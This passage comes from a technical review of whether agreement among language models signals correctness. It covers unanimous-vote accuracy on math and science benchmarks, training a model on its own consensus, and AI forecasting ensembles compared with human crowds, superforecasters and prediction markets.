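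| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 45.8% | 46.1% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

The predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for consensus accuracy and 0.9 points for the unanimous-error rate. The largest error was on AIME-2025, where the predicted accuracy was almost ten points too high. That benchmark has 30 questions, so the error is about three answers, and the measured accuracy is within the 90% prediction interval of 40% to 66%. The error on OlympiadBench is more informative because that benchmark has more questions. The panel was unanimously wrong on about 27 of them, and the predicted number was about 15.

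All seven of the beta model's accuracy predictions were too high. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all seven would fall on the same side only about once in 64 times, so the model may slightly overestimate accuracy. But its largest error on a second panel, made up of stronger models, was an underestimate. It predicted 79% accuracy on AIME-2024, and the measured accuracy was 90%.

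These predictions come from a fuller version of the formula that allows for several common wrong answers, each with its own probability. It replaces sᴹ with the sum of these probabilities, each raised to the power M. The version with a single s predicted a unanimous-error rate of 41.1% on MMLU-Pro, where the measured rate was 14.3%, and 0.5% on OlympiadBench, where it was 4.0%. Its average error was 4.6 percentage points, about five times that of the fuller version. The simple formula helps explain why unanimous votes differ, but it estimates the error rate poorly for a particular panel.

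The inputs also came from the answer keys of the benchmarks whose results the formula predicted. The close fit therefore means that a few summary numbers describe a panel well, which is easier than predicting its performance on new questions. One test took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks instead. The average error in accuracy was still only 2.4 points, but a and ρ again came from the benchmark being predicted. Nobody can measure a and ρ on a set of unresolvable claims, and the worked example is very sensitive to a.

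On GPQA, the panel was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 questions, and the grading program marked six of those 26 answers, or 23%, as wrong. Two of the six were correct but in a format the program didn't recognise, which leaves four wrong answers, or 15% of the 26.

In each of those four cases, the models shared a convention or an assumption. On one chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram, so the error was partly a matter of which unit was expected. On a physics question about a particle accelerator, all four set up the problem in the same way and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Four cases are too few to establish how shared errors usually arise, but these fit the idea that the models shared a tempting wrong answer better than the idea that their errors matched by chance.

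### When agreement guarantees a right answer

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, derive a guarantee that requires only a limit on how concentrated the wrong answers are, not the mean accuracy or the error correlation. Wrong answers are spread at level L if, in an unlimited number of answers to one question, the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of the wrong answers.

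Suppose the most common answer overall is wrong. Wrong answers cannot make up more than 100% of all answers, so this one has a share of at most 1/L. A top answer with a share above 1/L must therefore be right. The threshold is 50% for L = 2 and 33% for L = 3. For L = 1 it is 100%, which no share can exceed, so nothing is guaranteed. True/false claims, including the solvent claim, always have L = 1 because all the wrong answers are the same.

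On the hard questions, unanimous answers were right only 51% of the time with s = 0.5. This is compatible with the beta model, even though s = 0.5 corresponds to L = 2, where unanimity should guarantee a right answer. The guarantee applies to the share in an unlimited number of answers, and a panel supplies only a few. On a question that no member can answer, three members with s = 0.5 all give the tempting answer one time in eight.

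A larger panel makes a unanimous answer more reliable when members who are wrong often give different answers. In the beta model, with 20% accuracy and s = 0.5, going from three members to eight raises the share of unanimous answers that are right from 51% to 95%. The share rises only from 20% to 30% with s = 0.8, and it falls from 12% to 7% with s = 1. A larger unanimous panel can therefore be worse evidence than a smaller one on hard true/false claims, where all wrong answers are the same.

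Khanbayov and Kurban measured L with charts. A program drew each chart eight times from the same data, changing features such as the colours, fonts and plotting software, so the correct answer to each question stayed the same and was known exactly. Three small vision-language models each answered questions about 1,050 charts. The researchers compared each model's answers only with its own answers to the other drawings, so the result measures self-consistency under changes to the image and may not carry over to a panel of different models.

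On non-numerical questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 67%. These thresholds are not guaranteed to be high enough, because half of these wrong answers had an L at or below the median and could need a higher threshold. In 27% to 31% of the cases L was exactly 1, meaning that the model gave the same wrong answer every time it erred. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, only 86% to 92% of answers were right, depending on the model.

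Calculating L requires the right answer, so it can't be done for a question that is still open. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring L on questions with known answers and applying the threshold elsewhere. This has the same weakness as step five of the proposal, because L may be lower on the new questions. L varied by chart type in their data. For one model, 150 of the 215 wrong consensus answers were on scatter plots, and many of these had an L at or near 1.

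### Training a model on its own consensus

If agreement is a sign of accuracy, one might train models to agree. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this with one of their models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They treated its most common answer across the eight drawings of each chart as correct and trained the model on those answers, without using the real answers. They trained it on 250 charts of five types and kept two other types, pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, for testing.

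The accuracy of the model's consensus fell in all five repetitions of the training. It fell by 3.6 to 21.2 percentage points on the chart types used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on the other two types. On those two types, the model also agreed with itself more often after every run, so a curve fitted before the training would have assigned higher confidence to answers that had become less accurate.

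The likely explanation is that training on consensus strengthens whatever answer is already the most common, right or wrong. Results on scatter-plot questions partly support this. The model answered only 20% to 32% of them correctly before training. After training, its accuracy fell to between 0% and 6% on two of the three datasets but stayed roughly flat on the third.

Consensus training can also improve a model. Khanbayov and Kurban note that an earlier study with ordinary images reported gains on nine benchmarks. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 after training on the consensus of three other models, compared with 1.5 points from its own consensus and 5.5 from the true answers. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.5, 9.0 and 10.5 points, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the half-point advantage of the larger model's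 own consensus means little. Still, its nine-point gain from that consensus makes it unlikely that learning from a model's own answers was enough to cause the losses on charts.

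## Benchmark experiments: how often agreeing models are right

Benchmark tests of agreement seem to give contradictory results. Unanimous panels were nearly always right in mathematics, but voting barely improved on a single answer for yes/no questions about common sense, academic subjects and future events.

### Choosing among one model's answers

Besides testing the beta model, *LLMs as a Jury* compares consensus with other ways of selecting an answer. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and each method picked one. Self-consistency took the most common final answer. In self-scoring, Qwen graded each of its solutions from 0 to 10, and the method picked the one with the highest grade. For consensus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem without seeing the 12 solutions, and the method picked the solution whose answer matched most of theirs. The last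 column shows the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 12, which is the highest score any method could reach.

| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Consensus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
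| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME-2024, consensus picked a correct solution for 17 of the 30 problems, while self-consistency did so for 11. With so few problems, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the seven-point gain on OlympiadBench was measured on 674 problems. On GPQA, the gain was five questions out of 198, which could easily be chance.

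Some of the advantage may come from adding stronger models rather than different ones. DeepSeek's self-consistency scored 63.3% on AIME-2024, so using DeepSeek alone would have beaten consensus with Qwen's solutions. But when DeepSeek wrote the 12 solutions and Qwen took its place on the panel, consensus still added 20 points, reaching 83.3%. It also added a statistically significant 6.6 points on GPQA, so the result for science depends on which model writes the solutions.

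A further test held average accuracy fixed while comparing panels of different models with panels made by resampling each of the same models. On AIME-2024 the mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate, depending on their size. On AIME-2025 and GPQA the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points, which is hard to tell from zero.

Chen found a similar pattern with other models. Across all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote averaged 10 points below the panel's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on an easier mix of questions, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When Chen used only six models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

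### How often unanimous panels were right

Fitting the curve in step four of the proposal requires data on how accuracy changes with the agreement level. *LLMs as a Jury* reports this for its four models when each answered every question once.

| Benchmark | Consensus right, all questions | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
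| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME-2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Agreement was informative on all of these benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, the consensus was right on 92.5% of the unanimous questions and about half of the others. The perfect scores on AIME cover 16 questions in total. A panel that is wrong on 17% of its unanimous answers would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 16 right.

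The same study extended the idea to computer code. Because two correct programs rarely look alike, it counted programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. The consensus program passed the hidden tests on 95.2% of the 147 problems where all four agreed, and on 52.9% of the 17 where they split.

The figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are probably too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of this panel, scored 85% on MMLU-Pro in Chen's tests, but in *LLMs as a Jury* the panel's consensus scored 46%, and even always picking the best of Qwen's 12 answers would have scored only 49%. The methods section describes matching the letters of multiple-choice options, but the GPQA answers quoted in the appendix are numbers and phrases, and, as noted earlier, the grader rejected two correct ones. Chen's early grading program had similar trouble and mis-scored one model by 26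 points. A grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording can make a correct unanimous vote look like a shared error.

A larger panel did better in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five. Even if they chose the same wrong option on each of those five, 95 of their 100 unanimous answers were right. The five do not look like ordinary mistakes, because one question depended on a document that the models did not receive, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed legal doctrine, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option.

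The Colombian study nevertheless concludes that majority voting doesn't help, because the vote was less accurate than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average model by about 10 points, so it would help someone who doesn't know which model is best. But a calibration set that shows how far to trust the panel would also show which member is best, so it is fair to compare the vote with that member.

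### Polling on yes/no questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether voting helps on questions that have no convenient automatic check. They presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under its later title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. They took 25 answers per question from each of five open models, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B. They also pooled all 125 answers into one vote.

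They tried five rules for combining the answers:

- The majority rule counts every answer equally.
- The highest-confidence rule takes the answer given with the most stated confidence.
- Confidence weighting gives more weight to confident answers.
- Popularity weighting gives more weight to answers that the models expect to be common.
- The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted. It is designed for cases where a minority knows the truth and also knows that most others don't.

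The ranges below cover the separate models, and the last column is the majority vote of one model's 25 answers.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Single answer right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |
| BoolQ | General facts | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Com2Sense | Common sense | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
| Predict-the-Future | Events after the models' training | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |

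No rule consistently improved accuracy. On BoolQ, popularity weighting raised Gemma's accuracy by about nine points and lowered that of GPT-OSS-20B by seven. The surprisingly popular rule changed accuracy on BoolQ by between −1 and +6 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of that rule's answer was right 80% of the time in the pooled vote. With 100 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so a gain of two or three points, like the one on GPQA in *LLMs as a Jury*, could not have been detected.

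Voting failed on the four benchmarks for different reasons. On the forecasting questions, every model was about as accurate as a coin toss, so a vote had little knowledge to combine. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models did much worse than a coin toss. Its creators had rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and the models' first guess is usually wrong on a yes/no question that passes such a filter. The result shows that models can agree on a wrong answer, but not how common this is on other questions.

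The results on Com2Sense are odd. GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of questions. If both figures are right, at least 39% of the votes must have been correct on the questions that the majority got wrong. Votes that close should often change sides when the model is sampled again. Yet when the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark. The drop may have come from the researchers discarding unreadable replies and counting ties as "false". Without Com2Sense, there is little evidence that voting makes answers worse, but also no sign of a reliable gain.

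Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran 10,000 random-string prompts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as their overall answer frequencies predict and 1 when they always agree. Some pairs had values as high as 0.35. A shared tendency to choose option A cannot explain this, because kappa corrects for such tendencies, so these models must have responded in similar ways to the particular characters in each string.

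### Why the two sets of results differ

The two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Both find that asking one model the same question repeatedly soon stops helping. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the accuracy of self-consistency levelled off after about eight samples. On AIME-2024, 32 samples from Qwen scored 43.3%, while four different models answering once each scored 70.0%.

The studies also measured different things. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether a vote is more accurate than a single answer, but did not report how often the unanimous votes on their four benchmarks were right. The level of agreement can still separate right answers from wrong ones when voting doesn't improve accuracy, as with the two invented panels that both scored 70%. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against voting as a way to get better answers than against agreement as a measure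 of confidence.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes/no questions the most favourable setting for polling. In voting theory, though, polling should work better on open-ended questions, such as mathematics problems, because models that get them wrong can give different wrong answers.

They attribute the success of voting in mathematics to external checkers that filter out wrong answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since consensus in *LLMs as a Jury* worked without a checker. It doesn't fit their own data very well either. They drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the most common answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. For the best model, counting answers was therefore enough on 96% of the problems. But when the most common answer was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong answers.

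The solvent claim is more like the yes/no questions than a competition problem. It has only one possible wrong answer, and judging it requires evidence that the models may not have. So the 99.5% from MATH-500 would be a poor estimate of how far to trust five matching votes on it.

### When one model agrees with itself

In Ding's study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each question they were assigned. GPT-4.1 reached 80% self-consistency in 77% of its results on GPQA. Its accuracy on those results was 52%, only about four percentage points higher than its 48% accuracy over all its GPQA results. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and, unlike later models, does not reason at length before answering.

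Other models and prompts gave better results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate of 36% at the same level of self-consistency on the same questions. In a separate comparison, telling it to reason step by step reduced the rate from 39% to 28%. Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 questions, with ten answers per question, and found error rates of 20%, 36% and 43%. The largest of the three, Opus 4.7, was the most self-consistent but not the most accurate.

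Some of this self-consistency came from the order of the options rather than the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, and GPT-4.1 mini's in 35%. A model that favours a certain position can choose the same letter 50 times, yet give a different answer when the options are reordered.

The difficulty of the questions matters as much as the choice of model. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When all eight matched, they were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on a harder, expert-level set. To tell correct unanimous answers from wrong ones, they had the model search for evidence against its own answer and then answer again. Across their tests, wrong unanimous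 answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, and correct ones changed 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. A change was therefore a useful warning, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

### What the answer format does

Wrong answers are more likely to match by chance when a question has few options. Suppose three models are all wrong and each picks at random among the wrong options. On a yes/no question they always match. With four options they match one time in nine, and with ten options one time in 81. On an open-ended question, wrong answers rarely match unless something leads the models to the same mistake.

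Measures of shared error need to be compared with this chance level, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives none for its 87% rate of matching wrong answers. If 87% is the average share of the failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choices would average 67% when two models fail and 63% when three do, and a single failing model would always count as 100%. The excess over chance may be real, but it is much smaller than a reader would assume from the 87% figure.

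Ding calculated how often two models would choose the same wrong option by chance, allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and each Claude model were both wrong on 12 to 15 of the 46 questions they shared. On those questions, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant for two of the three Claude models.

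The high unanimous-error rate that *LLMs as a Jury* reports on MMLU-Pro, 14.3%, is more likely to come from tempting wrong options, faulty grading or errors in the answer key than from the number of options. The paper says that having ten options forces wrong answers to coincide, but four models choosing at random among the nine wrong options would all match only once in 729 times, so chance cannot explain the rate.

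Answer options also help models that don't know the answer. Chen gave the same models the same 79 GPQA questions with and without four answer options. Every model was wrong on ten of the questions (12.7%) without options, but on none with them. Removing the options lowered average accuracy from 66% to 51%, and the best model's from 91% to 77%. Some of the multiple-choice successes must have come from guessing or elimination. If 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would be wrong would be less than one in a million.

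Answer options therefore reduce how often every model on a panel is wrong, because a model sometimes guesses correctly, but they also make the remaining wrong answers more likely to match. Chen measured only the first effect, since the experiment did not record whether the free-response errors matched. A calibration curve that will be applied to true/false claims, like the one about the solvent, should be built from true/false questions.

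### Limits of an answer key

The models may have seen the answers during training. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and the AIME-2024 answers had been public for at least a year when the models in *LLMs as a Jury* came out. If models agree because they memorized a published solution, the fitted curve will overestimate how often agreeing models are right on new problems.

Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect, and they matter most where agreement is highest. Suppose 99% of a panel's unanimous answers are right and 2% of the entries in the key are wrong. The measured accuracy will be about 97%, and two-thirds of the apparent errors will be mistakes in the key. Ding found a GPQA question whose key listed B although all four models compared answered D, and judged that a minority of the questions were ambiguous or mislabelled. The scores in that study also look low. Claude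 Opus 4.7 got 58% on Ding's GPQA questions, while the best model in Chen's multiple-choice test got 91%. The questions and prompts differed, but the gap is large enough to make it doubtful that the model was wrong every time it was marked wrong. One Colombian question included an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", even though experts had reviewed the whole set.

For some subjects, the answer key is itself a human consensus. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring conversations. The models' agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human labels was only 0.52 to 0.60. The study concludes that the models share a bias, and similar patterns in their errors support this. But the two people who labelled the items had a kappa of only about 0.59 before they settled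 their differences, so the models matched the final labels roughly as well as the two people had matched each other.

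## Forecasting: ensembles of models against human crowds

Forecasts are the cleanest test of a panel of models because nobody knows the answers when the models make their predictions. But chance plays a large part in the outcomes, so small sets of forecasts provide little evidence of how reliable the panel is.

### How close the models have come to people

Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models for probabilities on 31 yes/no questions from a live tournament and took the median. Its accuracy was not statistically significantly different from that of a crowd of 925 people, but with 31 questions only a large difference would have been significant. Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a system that approached the accuracy of human crowds. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, attributes that system's gains to web search rather than to combining forecasts.

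The forecasting platform Metaculus has since held a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, for bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describe how it compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The ten bots qualify on questions that the professionals do not answer, so luck on the shared questions cannot get a bot onto the team. On a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is then

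100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports a latest score of −0.26 (p = 0.935) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The score and p-value imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could really be ahead by several points. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

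ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information, collects forecasts from an ensemble of models, and has another model study their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

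The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasts for that comparison in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked alone and under severe time pressure, although they do best in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services and so has an interest in the outcome, but the criticism is reasonable. A new round with human forecasters, planned for autumn 2026, should give a better comparison.

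### What adding members does

The summer tournament also tested a team of all 274 bots, which scored −12.08. On a yes/no question, this corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did, for example 62% instead of 70%. The ten-bot team's score corresponds to 69.8% instead of 70%.

Metaculus had examined team size in more detail in the spring. The best bot scored −4.51 on its own. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear difference between sizes. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 members.

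Adding members to a panel should help if the new members are about as accurate as the existing ones and make different mistakes. Neither condition held well in these tournaments. Metaculus added bots from best record to worst, so each new bot was expected to be weaker than the last, and the median of a very large team is close to the forecast of a middling bot. The best bots also had much in common. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final ensemble. This may explain why most of the gain came from the second bot.

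The results show that an unselected crowd can be much worse than a few members with good records. Someone with a calibration set can choose those members, as long as the final test uses different questions. The results don't show that large panels are bad in themselves, since nobody tried 274 bots of equal skill.

### Ways of combining probabilities

There are several reasonable ways to combine a panel's probabilities. Suppose five models give an event probabilities of 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%.

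The mean is 72% and the median is 70%. The log-odds mean converts each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), averages the results, and converts the average back to a probability. The five log-odds are 0.20, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.94. Their average is 1.16, which gives a combined forecast of 76%. The 95% forecast has more influence here than in the ordinary mean because log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%.

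Weights for combining the models' forecasts can be learned from their record on resolved questions. In logistic regression, a program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total from log-odds to a probability. Suppose the learned weights are 1 for each of the first four models and −1 for the fifth, and the constant is −1.5. The total is 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80 − 0.95 − 1.5 = 0.2, which converts to 55%. Because its weight is negative, a higher forecast from the fifth model lowers the combined forecast if the other four forecasts stay the same.

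The best method depends on how often events with forecasts like these happen. The last two columns show the average Brier score if such events happen 60% or 80% of the time.

| Method | Combined forecast | Average score at 60% | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72% | 0.254 | 0.166 |
| Median | 70% | 0.250 | 0.170 |
| Log-odds mean | 76% | 0.266 | 0.162 |
| Learned weights | 55% | 0.243 | 0.223 |
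| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The log-odds mean is the best of these methods if the panel is too cautious and the worst if it is overconfident, and only resolved questions can show which is the case.

### Fifteen models without search

Douven compared these methods on 15 models, with training data ending between March 2023 (Mistral 7B) and August 2025 (Claude Opus 4.6). The questions came from Manifold, a prediction market where people use play money to trade on the outcomes of events, and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Each question had at least 75 traders. Douven gave the models no web access and instructed them to think briefly and use only information from training.

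The main test used 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, later than any model's training data. The plain mean of the 15 forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The median scored 0.343, and the log-odds mean did worse still. Douven also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 earlier questions and applied them to the 94.

| Method | Brier score | Right side of 50% | True statement ranked above false one |
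|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.313 | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% | 65.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% | 63.3% |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. The plain mean scored 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had similar results on their forecasting questions.

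Douven concludes that language models can show the wisdom of crowds when their forecasts are combined by something better than simple averaging. The ranking figures give this some support, but most of the improvement in the Brier score could have come from caution. Always forecasting 50%, which requires no knowledge, would have lowered the score from the plain mean's 0.313 to 0.250, seven-eighths of the logistic regression's gain. The regression beat the plain mean on 46 of the 94 questions. Always forecasting 50% would also have beaten the mean on 46, the ones where the mean was on the wrong side of 50%. The neural network scored worse than always forecasting 50% would have.

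Douven attributes the gain to the regression exploiting differences between the models' errors. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated with how unusual its errors were (0.48) but hardly with its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, however, a correlation at least as strong as 0.48, in either direction, would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

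Douven also searched for a simple formula that imitated the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracted Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applied the logistic function to the difference. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as the regression. But its output always falls between 27% and 73%, so it too avoids large errors by staying near the middle. Up to 48 of the 94 questions were also used to find the formula, so its score is less impressive than the regression's.

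These models worked under much tighter limits than the bots on Metaculus, so the scores don't indicate how well current systems forecast. The experiment does show that a consensus among models can be very weak evidence when they have no relevant information.

### Outcomes that leaked into the training data

Douven needed the 94 clean questions because many of the others in the original set of 208 had resolved before some models finished training. Eleven models had such questions, and all eleven did better on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44% of those that resolved later.

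The five small models that Douven ran locally help test whether the earlier questions were simply easier. Their training data ended in 2023 or 2024, so they could have seen few or none of the outcomes. Their mean forecast scored 0.345 on the full set and 0.340 on the clean questions. The mean forecast of the ten larger commercial models worsened from 0.254 to 0.312, and their advantage over the small models shrank from 36% to 9%. Since the two sets were about equally difficult for the small models, leaked outcomes are the most likely reason for the larger models' decline.

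Li, Li and Cong found no such drop in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). They gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, again without search. The four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024, and between 0.183 and 0.192 on those that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward.

Leakage may still have affected the questions that were in the news. Every Claude model did worse on the most heavily traded third of the newer questions than on the least traded third, but at least as well when the questions were older. A model is more likely to have read the outcome of a famous event than of an obscure one, so an average over thousands of small markets can hide the effect.

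Resolution dates also need to be checked against the end of each model's training data. Li and colleagues list January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, yet they count every question that resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to it. About 480 of those 1,152 questions resolved inside its training period. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because a model asked to forecast from a past date may still use later knowledge (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-SoccerArena*).

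Leaked outcomes distort the calibration curve most where agreement is highest. Suppose a panel of models has memorized the outcomes of 25 out of 100 questions and is unanimous and right on all 25. On the other 75, it is unanimous 30 times and right on 24 of those. The curve will show that 49 of 55 unanimous forecasts were right, or 89%, but only 80% of the real unanimous forecasts were. Recording forecasts before the events, as the tournaments do, prevents this.

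### Prices as a common source

A model with web access can look up what people already think. If five models all find the same market price and adjust it slightly, they will agree closely, but their agreement will add little evidence beyond the price itself.

ForecastBench makes it easy to compare forecasters with human crowds because half its questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms. On these questions, forecasters see the crowd's forecast, which is ten days old when their own is due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market forecasts supplied to it. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the market price. After a correction for the large number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system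 and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

The benchmark's organisers also run their own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on an index from 0 to 100, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. The typical run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models therefore gained nearly all their apparent skill from the price, and their forecasts still scored slightly worse than the price alone.

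Market prices also outperformed Douven's models, which could not look them up. On the full set of 208 questions, the closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098, compared with 0.266 for the models' mean. Closing prices reflect news from after the models' training data ended, so Douven also compared each model with the market price on its training cutoff date. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

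That comparison is less fair than it looks for the newest models. Three-quarters of the questions had already resolved when Sonnet 4.6's training data ended, and for those the market "forecast" is the closing price. The three GPT-5 models give a better comparison because their training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved. They scored 0.328 to 0.347, against 0.204 for the market on that date, so the market's lead is real. Douven sees no conflict with Schoenegger and colleagues, because a market in which traders keep reacting to news and to each other is harder to beat than a crowd that answers once.

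A panel of models can be less accurate than a market and still add information to the market price. Alur and colleagues (2025) tested this with the AIA Forecaster, a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. On questions from heavily traded markets, it was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint covering 25 rounds of ForecastBench, Vaticinus Research found that leading models add almost no information to the price, with no improvement as models grew. The AIA Forecaster's search and reconciliation may explain the difference, since they gave it more to add than a model working from a prompt and a price.

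Schröder and colleagues observed a panel with access to betting odds at the 2026 football World Cup. Seven models from different companies forecast all 104 matches, with and without web search. When they could search, their written reasons mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often. The best model scored 0.497 two hours before kick-off, and the bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498. (These Brier scores add up the errors on win, draw and loss, so giving each outcome a third scores 0.667.)

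Access to market prices improves the models' forecasts but creates a problem for calibration, because a curve fitted to those forecasts partly measures how reliable markets are. No market has a price for the solvent claim, so the models would have to judge it without the prices that made their forecasts accurate. A calibration set meant for unresolvable claims should therefore withhold crowd forecasts from the models, including any quoted in news articles, even though the models will do worse without them.

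### Clustered questions and AI resolvers

A set of forecasts can contain far less evidence than its size suggests. The World Cup study collected 8,736 forecasts by varying the model, prompt, timing and access to search, but they covered only 104 matches. Schröder and colleagues therefore used the match as the unit in their statistical tests, and found no significant difference between any of the 21 pairs of models.

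Different questions can also depend on the same event. An unexpected election result may settle questions about the presidency, several states, the currency and a cabinet post, and a panel that misjudged the election will probably be wrong on all of them. Suppose a calibration set has 300 questions in 30 groups of ten, and the panel's errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula that Hossain and colleagues use for judges, each group counts as about 1.8 independent questions and the whole set as about 55. Metaculus gives some related questions in its bot tournaments less weight for this reason. When a calibration set is split into a part for fitting the curve and a part for testing it, all questions about one event should go into the same part.

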